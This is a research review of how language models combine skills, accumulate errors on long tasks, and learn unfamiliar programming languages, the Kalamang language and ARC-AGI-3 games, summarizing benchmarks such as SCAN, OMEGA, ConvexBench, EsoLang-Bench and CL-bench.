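The best-known early failure is from 2018, when Lake and Baroni introduced the SCAN test in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained small networks from scratch to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The training data included "jump" only by itself, but other verbs in many combinations. On new commands such as "jump twice", even the best network got only about 1% right.

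Large pretrained models later overcame this. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues had an OpenAI model break each command into smaller ones and solve them in order. With 14 examples, the model scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer commands. On that version, it scored only 16% when it reasoned step by step without first breaking up the command. The model may have seen SCAN in training, but that can't explain the difference between the two methods.

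In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to apply two letter transformations in a row and write out the intermediate result. Models trained on three of the four possible pairings almost never got the fourth right. However, training on only two transformations gives a model little reason to learn a general method for applying one after another. Li and Webb's small models likewise needed more than two rules before they reliably represented a rule separately from the words.

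Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *OMEGA*, with harder mathematics and pretrained models. They wrote 40 problem generators, used RL to train open Qwen models on individual skills, and tested them on problems that need two skills at once. After training, the models often solved more than 69% of single-skill problems but improved little on the combinations. They did improve noticeably on harder versions of the same problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an octagon.

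One of the published examples weakens the evidence that models can't combine skills. The model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. It is then asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that only combined these two skills would miss it. It would also have to use complex roots, or realize that a method for whole numbers works for polynomials. A model that fails at this may therefore lack a skill rather than the ability to combine skills.

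### How small errors build up

A model can also know exactly how to combine its skills and still fail because it makes an occasional mistake. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.98. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, the chance that it finishes without an error is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If a model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about an 82% chance of finishing a ten-step task correctly and about a 13% chance of finishing a 100-step task correctly. A graph of these scores looks like a collapse, although the model is just as good at the last step as at the first. If it made an error in one step in 1,000 instead, it would finish the 100-step task correctly about 90% of the time.

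A model can fail a multi-step task because it makes errors in individual steps or because it doesn't know how to combine them. To tell which, researchers can measure its accuracy on the steps and calculate how often it should complete the whole task. Dziri, Lu and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. The school method needs nine products of single digits for the first task and 16 for the second. If errors had built up at a constant rate, accuracy on four-digit numbers would have been about 0.59^(16/9), or 39%, far above the 4% observed. From further experiments, Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen rather than following the method.

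### Apple's puzzles

The most widely discussed study of long tasks is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The models also reasoned less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room to reason longer. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

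The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the ten-disk puzzle in only about 36% of attempts. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that models had to list every move within a limited output, and that some wrote that they were stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, models could solve the 15-disk puzzle. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which groups have to cross in a small boat, had no solution, and that Apple had counted the models' answers to these as failures.

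*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with solvable river-crossing puzzles, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi once it had about eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages, so output limits were only part of the problem.

One of Apple's results doesn't fit a constant error rate either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. The Apple researchers suggested that larger river crossings are rare on the web. This explanation, based on training coverage, is plausible, but the two puzzles also differ in other ways.

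Software can reduce the build-up of errors by checking each step. If three independent attempts at a step are each right 98% of the time, the majority answer is right about 99.9% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 13% to about 89%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used a more elaborate form of voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software had already divided the puzzle into single moves, so the result shows that errors can be controlled but doesn't show that a model can plan such a long solution.

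### Deeply nested formulas

*ConvexBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could tell if a function is convex, concave or neither. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with x². Simple rules cover functions nested inside other functions. For instance, an increasing convex function of a convex function is convex, so e raised to the power x² is convex. The benchmark nested functions up to 100 deep, which required many such steps but no advanced mathematics.

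The models were scored with F1, which combines how many items of each type a model finds with how often it is right when it names that type. The scores of GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B, an open model, fell from 1.0 at depth 2 to about 0.2 at depth 100, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to about 0.46. A score of 0.2 is close to what a model would get by always answering "neither". Each type made up a third of the test, so such a model would be right a third of the time and have an F1 of about 0.17. The models' answers shifted towards "neither" as depth increased. They recognized fewer and fewer convex and concave functions, but still recognized most of the functions that were neither.

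The formulas averaged under 2,000 tokens even at depth 100, so they easily fitted in the prompt. Liu and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found two main problems. The models misread brackets, treating g(h(x) + k(x)) as g(h(x)) + k(x), and they stopped checking every layer and instead guessed from a few familiar features.

When a program split the formula into a list of short definitions, the stronger models scored close to 1.0 even at large depths, though they still had to work through the whole list in one go. So they must have learned the rules and been able to apply them in sequence. Most of GPT-5's collapse came from misreading the formula or giving up on it.

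Smaller models needed more help, so Liu and colleagues had them judge one definition at a time, showing only the earlier results it depended on. This brought Qwen3-30B to a perfect score of 1.0 at depth 100, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.82 at that depth but wasn't perfect throughout. With this method, though, the software determines what to combine and in what order, and the model makes only the individual judgements.

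Liu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning becomes fragile as earlier results pile up. Their better evidence is that models improved when they no longer saw irrelevant earlier results. Their finding that the first mistake tended to come later in longer chains is weaker evidence, because a longer chain has more late steps, so the first mistake would come later on average even at a constant error rate.

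### Unseen maps and longer paths

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (2026), Tong, Ye and colleagues separated the two causes of failure more directly. They trained small models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some roads blocked. The models first saw random walks on every map, which taught them the layouts, and then practised shortest paths on only one map. At test time, the models had to give the whole route at once, without reasoning first.

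On the other maps, the models found over 90% of shortest paths, as long as the paths were no longer than the shortest paths they had trained on. The random walks had covered every map, so this wasn't a new domain. But the models had trained to find shortest paths only on different maps, so the combination was new in a fairly strict sense.

The models did much worse on longer paths, even on the map they were trained on. Tong and colleagues split each long path into halves of familiar length and tested the models on each.

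| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half paths solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole path solved, when both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The models solved 53% of the longest paths. If their only errors had been in the halves, they would have solved about 80% (0.893² ≈ 0.80). Even when a model could solve both halves, it often failed to find the whole path, and this happened more often as paths got longer. Tong and colleagues call this *recursive instability*.

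The comparison is a little unfair because splitting the path reveals its midpoint. Someone who can drive from Lyon to Dijon and from Dijon to Paris may still not know that the best route from Lyon to Paris goes through Dijon. Some of the 27-point gap may come from the difficulty of finding the midpoint rather than of joining the halves.

Adding a small number of 32- and 34-step paths to the training data helped more than anything else Tong and colleagues tried. These paths made up only about 1% of the data, but they raised success on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Adding far more paths of 22 and 24 steps did little, and adding 80-step paths made performance worse. Reinforcement learning never beat the best result from training on worked examples. Having the model produce ten paths and keeping the shortest raised scores, but they still fell as paths got longer.

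The models might have done better if they could have written out their reasoning. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also tested models on grid maps and found that longer solutions were harder but written reasoning steps helped considerably.

Tong and colleagues also found that covering more of the places on the training map prepared a model for other maps better than combining the same places in more ways. The same was true when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 mathematics exercises of one type. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the exercises covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 74% when they covered fewer sets with ten times as many questions on each. This gives some support to the hope that training on the parts will be enough, although some variety in the combinations was still necessary.

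### Teaching a model to combine

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies failed to get models to combine skills because they never rewarded it. They made up 25 functions that change text and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, and func_15 puts each character in quotation marks. They first taught the small model Llama-3.1-8B what each function does, then showed it only the names, so it had to remember what the functions do and work out the result of, say, func_15(func_16("aab")).

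One of the models then continued training with RL on single functions only, and became about 90% accurate on them. If it had failed two-function problems only by getting individual functions wrong, it would have solved about 81% of them. It solved fewer than 25%, and almost none with three functions. This is clear evidence that the model had learned the individual functions but not how to combine them.

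Other models were trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems that combined two functions. Their accuracy then rose from 5% to about 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although they had trained on neither. The test used functions that had not appeared in the RL problems, so the models can't have memorized particular pairs. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems produced almost no improvement on longer ones, so the training method mattered as well as the data.

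The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. After RL on the string problems, a model that already knew Countdown's basic operations scored 35% on three-level problems without practising any combined Countdown problems. The general-skill view predicts this kind of transfer, since Countdown has nothing to do with repeated letters. But the model still failed most of the three-level problems, and it needed to know the basic operations first.

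If Yuan and colleagues are right, the weak result in OMEGA is partly due to its training, which rewarded individual skills but never a combination of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practising individual skills helps less with combined tasks.

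*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter requirement. It used RL to train models on chains of three to five algebra problems, in which later problems depend on earlier answers. A model improved greatly if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible explanation is that RL can only reinforce successes that already happen. Yuan's model occasionally solved a combined problem before it practised any, while the model in *Select and Improve* may never have done so.

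Several other studies support the claim that RL can teach models to combine skills. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, trained a model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew its pretraining data exactly. After RL, it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts, so RL had done more than help it pick the right answer from those it could already produce. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, point out that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with handling longer problems. They analysed the structure of Countdown solutions and found that, after RL, models could handle both more numbers and unseen arrangements of operations, though some lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

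The gains tend to shrink as problems get further from those in training. *Composition Collapse* (2026) examines whether models can chain facts they reliably know. RL on chains of depth 2 and 4 improved results by 20 points at depth 6 but by only 7 at depth 8. Training on depth 8 closed most of the gap there, so the model's design did not prevent it from handling such chains. This looks much like Tong's result with paths, and the coverage view explains both quite well.

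### Larger models

Almost all the experiments that controlled what a model practised used small models, because outsiders can't retrain frontier ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) used somewhat larger models, with up to 30 billion weights. It joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. When RL included these pairs, accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Yuan's basic finding therefore holds for more realistic problems and larger models, though 30 billion weights is probably still small by frontier standards.

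Outsiders can test frontier models only as finished products. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that the accuracy of the best reasoning models at the time fell to nearly zero on the most complex OMEGA problems. The models often found the right answer early, then checked it at length and sometimes abandoned it. More recently, GPT-5's performance collapsed on nested formulas, but OpenAI has replaced that model too.

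The physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra solved in TheoPhysEval require many techniques in sequence, and a model with a 2% chance of error at each step would rarely finish one correctly. But Astra could run programs to do many of the steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that models could fail on unfamiliar problems purely because the problems had many layers, but did not find the same collapse when models could write and run code.

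OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many problems that combine techniques from physics and mathematics. Astra's success is good evidence that a frontier model can carry out long combinations of skills it knows well, but not that it could do so without practice at combining them. In a new domain, it would first have to learn the individual skills.

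## Learning unfamiliar languages and rules from documents

When the training data barely covers a domain, a model may still be able to learn it from a manual, as programmers do with a new language. Programming languages are convenient for testing this because a computer can check the answers and researchers can set the same problems in a familiar language for comparison. Tests that use human languages or invented rules are harder to grade, but they cover material closer to what most people would want a model to learn.

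### Five esoteric languages

People invent *esoteric* programming languages as experiments or jokes rather than for practical use. Brainfuck, for example, began as an experiment in how small a compiler could be, according to *The Hacker Folk Art of Esoteric Coding* in The MIT Press Reader. Sharma and Chopra released EsoLang-Bench in March 2026 and revised it in May. It tests models on 80 short programming problems in five of these languages: Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, whose programs look like scenes from a play. GitHub has about 340 times as many public repositories tagged for Python as for Brainfuck, and over 60,000 times as many as for Shakespeare.

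A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters, and the computer can move through it in any of four directions. This one prints "Hello World!":

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The part in quotation marks puts the characters on a stack. The text runs backwards because the last character in is the first one out. The `>` sends the computer right, `:` copies the top character, `#` skips the comma, and `_` tests the copy. If there is a character, `_` turns the computer left, and the comma prints the original. The computer then skips the colon, reaches `>` and turns right again. Once the stack is empty, the computer continues past `_` to `@`, which ends the program.

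The problems ranged from adding two whole numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Each prompt included a manual of roughly 100 lines, with the full instruction set, short examples and common mistakes. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests.

The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model scored above 11.2% in any esoteric language. GPT-5.4 reached that score by solving nine problems in Befunge-98, when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. It solved at most five problems in Brainfuck, two in Shakespeare, one in Unlambda and none in Whitespace. None of the five models tested solved any problem in these languages beyond the 20 easiest.

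Sharma and Chopra reported that adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 points on average, though the individual scores they list give an average gain of only about 0.3. They contrast this with Pyth, a compact relative of Python, for which Michael Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. In a conference abstract, Sharma and Chopra concluded that in-context learning "primarily activates training priors", meaning that examples mostly help a model use what it already knows.

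The zero for Whitespace probably has a more mundane explanation. The models may have had more trouble delivering an invisible program in a chat reply than working out what it should do. The three worked examples for Whitespace solved three of the 80 test problems, according to Sharma and Chopra's own list, although Sharma and Chopra write elsewhere that the examples gave no solutions away. Copying the examples would have scored 3.8%, yet every model scored zero. Models often added visible text, such as a line of English before the program. Sharma and Chopra describe Whitespace as a language that ignores visible characters, but their interpreter rejected programs that contained any.

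### The same languages with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six coding agents in June on four of the languages, omitting Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in one long session, with a manual, files it could keep between problems, and unlimited use of an interpreter. It could submit up to three programs per problem, and after each one the only feedback was how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed.

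| Problems solved out of 80 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 missed one problem out of 320. The researchers ran two more sessions for each agent and language, and no count varied by more than two. In March, Sharma and Chopra had reported a best coding-agent result of 13.8%, on Brainfuck, and concluded that running the code only partly made up for the missing training data.

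The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, which the researchers call *metaprogramming*. Brainfuck has a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and eight commands that do things like add one to a cell, move to the next cell or print a cell as a character. The letter H is character number 72, so the Python expression `"+" * 72 + "."` produces a Brainfuck program that adds one 72 times and prints H.

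Adding two whole numbers is much harder. The digits arrive as separate characters and a cell can't hold anything above 255, so the program has to add digit by digit and carry. Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, but it failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that tracked what each cell held and could copy, compare and carry. It used the library to generate a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and reused the library for later problems.

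Sharma and colleagues then made the two strongest agents write the languages directly instead of generating the code with Python. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29, and both also did much worse on Befunge-98. The generators did not have to be in Python. With JavaScript generators, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77, and with Rust they solved 55 and 79.

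Weaker agents gained little from written advice based on Opus's work. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. When the researchers also supplied Python helper code that contained no solutions, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini 53, but Haiku 4.5 solved only 7. More interpreter runs did not help Haiku either, although they helped Opus a good deal. The adaptation view holds that tools and time matter most on unfamiliar tasks, but evidently this is true only for models that are good enough to use them.

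### Transfer or escape

These results could mean that programming skill transferred to a new language. To write a generator, an agent has to know exactly what each command does, plan where to keep each number, and find its own mistakes. Human programmers work similarly, since they rarely write machine code by hand when a compiler can produce it. The agents also came up with the idea of writing generators unprompted.

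The other reading is that the models mostly avoided working in the new language. Once an agent has wrapped Brainfuck's eight commands in a few Python functions, it can do the rest of its thinking in Python, which is very familiar to it. Public code presumably includes Brainfuck generators too, so the method itself may not have been new to the models.

The scores without generators suggest that both readings are partly right. GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing the language directly, compared with at most five in the earlier tests, though the agents also had longer sessions and a manual with more practical tips. It could not solve the other 50 problems that it had solved with a generator. Some of that loss may have another cause, because the researchers enforced the ban on generators by removing the agents' command line, which has other uses.

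Agents' skill in familiar languages was a poor predictor of their success in unfamiliar ones. Kimi K2.5 had solved 79 of the 80 problems in Python, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in Python projects, it scored 76.8% against 79.6% for Opus 4.6. Yet it averaged 11% across the four esoteric languages, while Opus averaged 87%. Kimi used a different harness, but when the researchers moved Opus and GPT-5.4 to that harness, neither lost more than two problems in Brainfuck or Befunge-98. Opus's advantage, which hardly showed in ordinary programming, could come from a general skill at building and testing tools or from more training on long command-line sessions.

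Working in a familiar language and translating the result is also possible only in some domains. An agent can use Python to generate Brainfuck because the two languages describe the same computations, so it can translate exactly from one to the other. A lawyer who moves to a country with a different legal system has no exact way to translate her old arguments.

### Hard by design

One objection to EsoLang-Bench is that it measures how awkward its languages are rather than how unfamiliar. Sharma and Chopra reply by pointing to olympiad mathematics, to models' success in Rust, which is less common than Python, and to ConvexBench, where accuracy on nested formulas fell gradually with depth. In the esoteric languages, accuracy dropped to zero beyond the easiest problems. The comparison with Rust doesn't settle much, because Rust's designers wanted people to use it. Sharma and Chopra also weaken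 their reply by attributing the benchmark's difficulty to deliberately exotic syntax as well as scarce data, and in the main text they call the syntax more important.

The June scores also favour the sceptic, because once the agents had tools, the design of a language seems to have mattered more than its rarity. Brainfuck has by far the most public repositories of the four languages, but Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini scored lowest in it. Every agent did at least as well in Whitespace as in any other language, though Whitespace has only about a sixteenth as many repositories as Brainfuck. Whitespace has built-in commands for multiplying and for reading and printing whole numbers, all of which Brainfuck lacks.

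The programmer Armin Ronacher reported a similar experience with more ordinary programming languages. He wrote in February 2026 that agents don't necessarily struggle with new languages. He found them passable, though not great, at the forthcoming version of Zig if he pointed them to the right documentation. They sometimes did badly in Swift, even though it is well represented in training data, because the tools for building Apple applications are so painful to use.

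EsoLang-Bench is therefore weaker evidence for the coverage view than it seemed in March. It showed that frontier models could not reliably write these languages in a chat reply, even when given the manual, but it did not show that they couldn't learn to work in them.

### Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. Unlike code, a Kalamang sentence can't be checked by running it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), which tests how well models translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), a model gets a comprehensive grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with translations.

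Tanzer and colleagues scored translations from 0 to 100 by how much their character sequences overlapped with those of a reference translation. The best model at the time scored 44.7 when translating from Kalamang into English, and a person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the materials in its prompt, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person. The model appeared to have learned the language by reading its grammar, as a linguist might.

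*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock et al., 2024) separated a grammar book's translated example sentences from its grammar explanations and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. In one test sentence, Gemini got the general meaning with either the whole book or the examples alone, but it was more accurate with the examples alone, correctly using "two" and "are" where the other version had "is". The explanations did sometimes help. In one sentence, Gemini correctly translated "one hundred" when it had only the explanations but missed the number when it had only the examples.

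The model had seen little or no Kalamang in training and could translate some of it after reading a few hundred sentences, so this is still a kind of learning. But it fits the coverage view better than Google's result had suggested. The model seems to have matched new sentences to similar ones in the prompt, so the prompt supplied the coverage that the training data lacked. A learner who relied on the grammar, by contrast, could build sentences unlike any of the examples.

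In the programming study, weaker agents similarly gained almost nothing from written advice and a great deal from working code. In both cases, models made better use of something they could copy or adapt than of an explanation. The comparison is loose because the advice described a strategy, not the rules of the language. The pattern may not hold for the strongest models, since those used on Kalamang date from 2024 and GPT-5.4 didn't need to be given any helper code.

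More recent work has mostly used Kalamang to test ways of storing a long text, rather than whether a model can apply a grammatical rule it has read. *Cartridges* compresses the text into a representation that a model can reuse, and *SIEVE* (2026) trains the information into the weights. *SIEVE* sensibly leaves out sample sentences to keep them from leaking into training data, but the test has been around since 2023, and current models may already have trained on some of its material.

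### Rules and facts written for a test

Researchers can avoid that problem for a while by writing the documents themselves. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 documents and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some documents are entirely fictional, such as the laws and court decisions of an invented country. Others change real material, for instance by altering a scientific definition, and the rest cover very recent or specialized subjects. The documents average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000.

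Dou and colleagues checked that the tasks depend on the documents by giving a model the tasks alone, and it solved fewer than 1%. With the documents, ten frontier models solved 17.2% on average, and GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%. Many failures came from ignoring information in the document, and others from trouble with long texts or following instructions. Some documents contradict what models learned in training, so a model that relies on that training will get those tasks wrong.

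The scores look worse than they are because the grading is very strict. As Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page explains, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every one of its criteria. A task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each criterion with probability 0.92, and its errors were independent, it would solve about

0.92^16.6 ≈ 25%

of the tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.1 did. Errors on the same task probably tend to occur together, in which case GPT-5.1 met fewer than 92% of the criteria, but 23.7% still doesn't mean that it failed to learn three quarters of the material. Nor does the test without documents show that novelty is what makes the tasks hard. For that, researchers would need tasks about familiar material with equally strict grading, much as EsoLang-Bench has its problems in Python.

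*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) suggests that most of the difficulty is not in working out hidden rules. It traced about 17,500 requirements back to the tasks and documents. The text stated 71.6% of them explicitly, and only 0.4% could not be derived from it. Still, twelve methods meant to help models use the documents gave only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. A model that easily finds and follows a single rule may still overlook one when there are 17 to follow.

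The 23.7% dates from February 2026, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1 several times since, so it is a poor guide to what the best models can do now. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test with somewhat newer results, made up of 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life* reports that GPT-5.5 did best of twelve models, at 22.2%, and that the average was 14.5%. Pass rates changed a lot when the testers accepted answers that met only some of the criteria, though the ranking of the models stayed about the same. These tasks test whether a model can piece together untidy information, so they are weaker evidence of whether it can learn a new field.

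In another category of the original benchmark, the model has to find the pattern in experimental data or work out how a simulated environment behaves from a description, without being given the rules. One task uses measurements of charged particles spiralling through a magnetic field. Dou and colleagues found this the hardest of their four categories, with an average of only 11.8% solved. A model working from a document can't run another experiment when the data are inconclusive.

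## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

A manual only helps in a domain whose rules someone has already worked out. Players of the games in ARC-AGI-3 aren't told the rules or even the goal, and have to discover both by trying things. ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of a benchmark that François Chollet started in 2019. He and his colleagues introduced each new version as models caught up with the previous one.

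### The grid puzzles

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and its puzzles often need several rules in sequence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a person takes about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of a private set of puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5% with test-time training, and in 2025 the winner scored 24% on the harder second version of the benchmark. These entrants had limited computing power. Without that limit, the commercial model Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 89.2% on the second by June 2026, according to ARC Prize's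 *Results*.

A system can do fairly well on the ARC-AGI puzzles without being able to do anything else. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with only 7 million weights and no pretraining on text that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-4o had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Commercial models had probably also trained on the format, since Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code unprompted. Even if the model had guessed that the numbers stood for colours, picking two of the ten colours at random would have given the right pair only about once in 90 tries. The foundation concluded that a benchmark's private tasks need to come from a different distribution than its public ones.

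### Games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and has 135 games, which its designers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though some games don't allow all of these actions. A key that rotates an object in one game may do something else in another. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and explains how to send a move. Nothing changes on the screen until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

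Each game is a series of levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They had programs play up to a million random moves to make sure nobody could get through the later levels by luck.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public games should be of limited use.

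Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that each game passed this test, so a typical person who tried all 135 might fail many of them.

### How the score works

The foundation scores how efficiently a system learns a game, measured in actions. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the AI's score for the level is

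S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A level that the AI doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The score for the game is the weighted average of its level scores, and the overall score is the average across games.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of the five levels. An AI takes 10, 12, 20 and 20 actions on the first four and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 0.694, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its score for the game is

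(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.694 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 27.6%.

The AI completed four of five levels, which would have earned 66.7% if it had been as efficient as a human. Without the squaring, it would have scored about 41%.

Because of this formula, a model can make some progress and still score low. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a level completed at this limit scores only 4%. A model that finished the first two levels of every five-level game at that pace would score 0.8% overall. If it finished every level at that pace, it would score 4%. It would score higher, 6.7%, if it completed only the first level of each game but did so as efficiently as a person.

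An AI can score up to 1.15², or about 1.32, on a level where it beats the baseline. This can make up for slower play on other levels of the same game, but a game's score cannot exceed its weighted share of completed levels. A model must therefore complete every level to score 100%, but it doesn't have to beat the baseline on each one.

### How earlier models failed

When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best of the four frontier models tested. In an August 2025 preview competition on an early version, a much simpler system scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small network that learned which actions changed the picture and then tried a great many of them. The games were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

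ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Researchers used AI agents to compare each model's reasoning with the right strategy, then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen one key turn the container and another dip it, but it never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

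Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea. The coverage view predicts this mistake, because a model that relies on the nearest familiar example will go wrong when that example is misleading.

Some early successes were accidental. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. Completing the level gave it no information about why it had won, and it never corrected the assumption in the second level, where it had to push shapes into matching places.

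### From 7.8% to 100%

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize found that, with reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level.

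Astra's notes show how it kept track of a game. In one game with movable coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 in a particular order. In another, it recorded the turn number, its character's coordinates and direction, and that the character was carrying nothing. The notes are a working description of the game that Astra could use to plan several moves ahead. Opus 4.7 had failed to build such a description from the same kind of observations.

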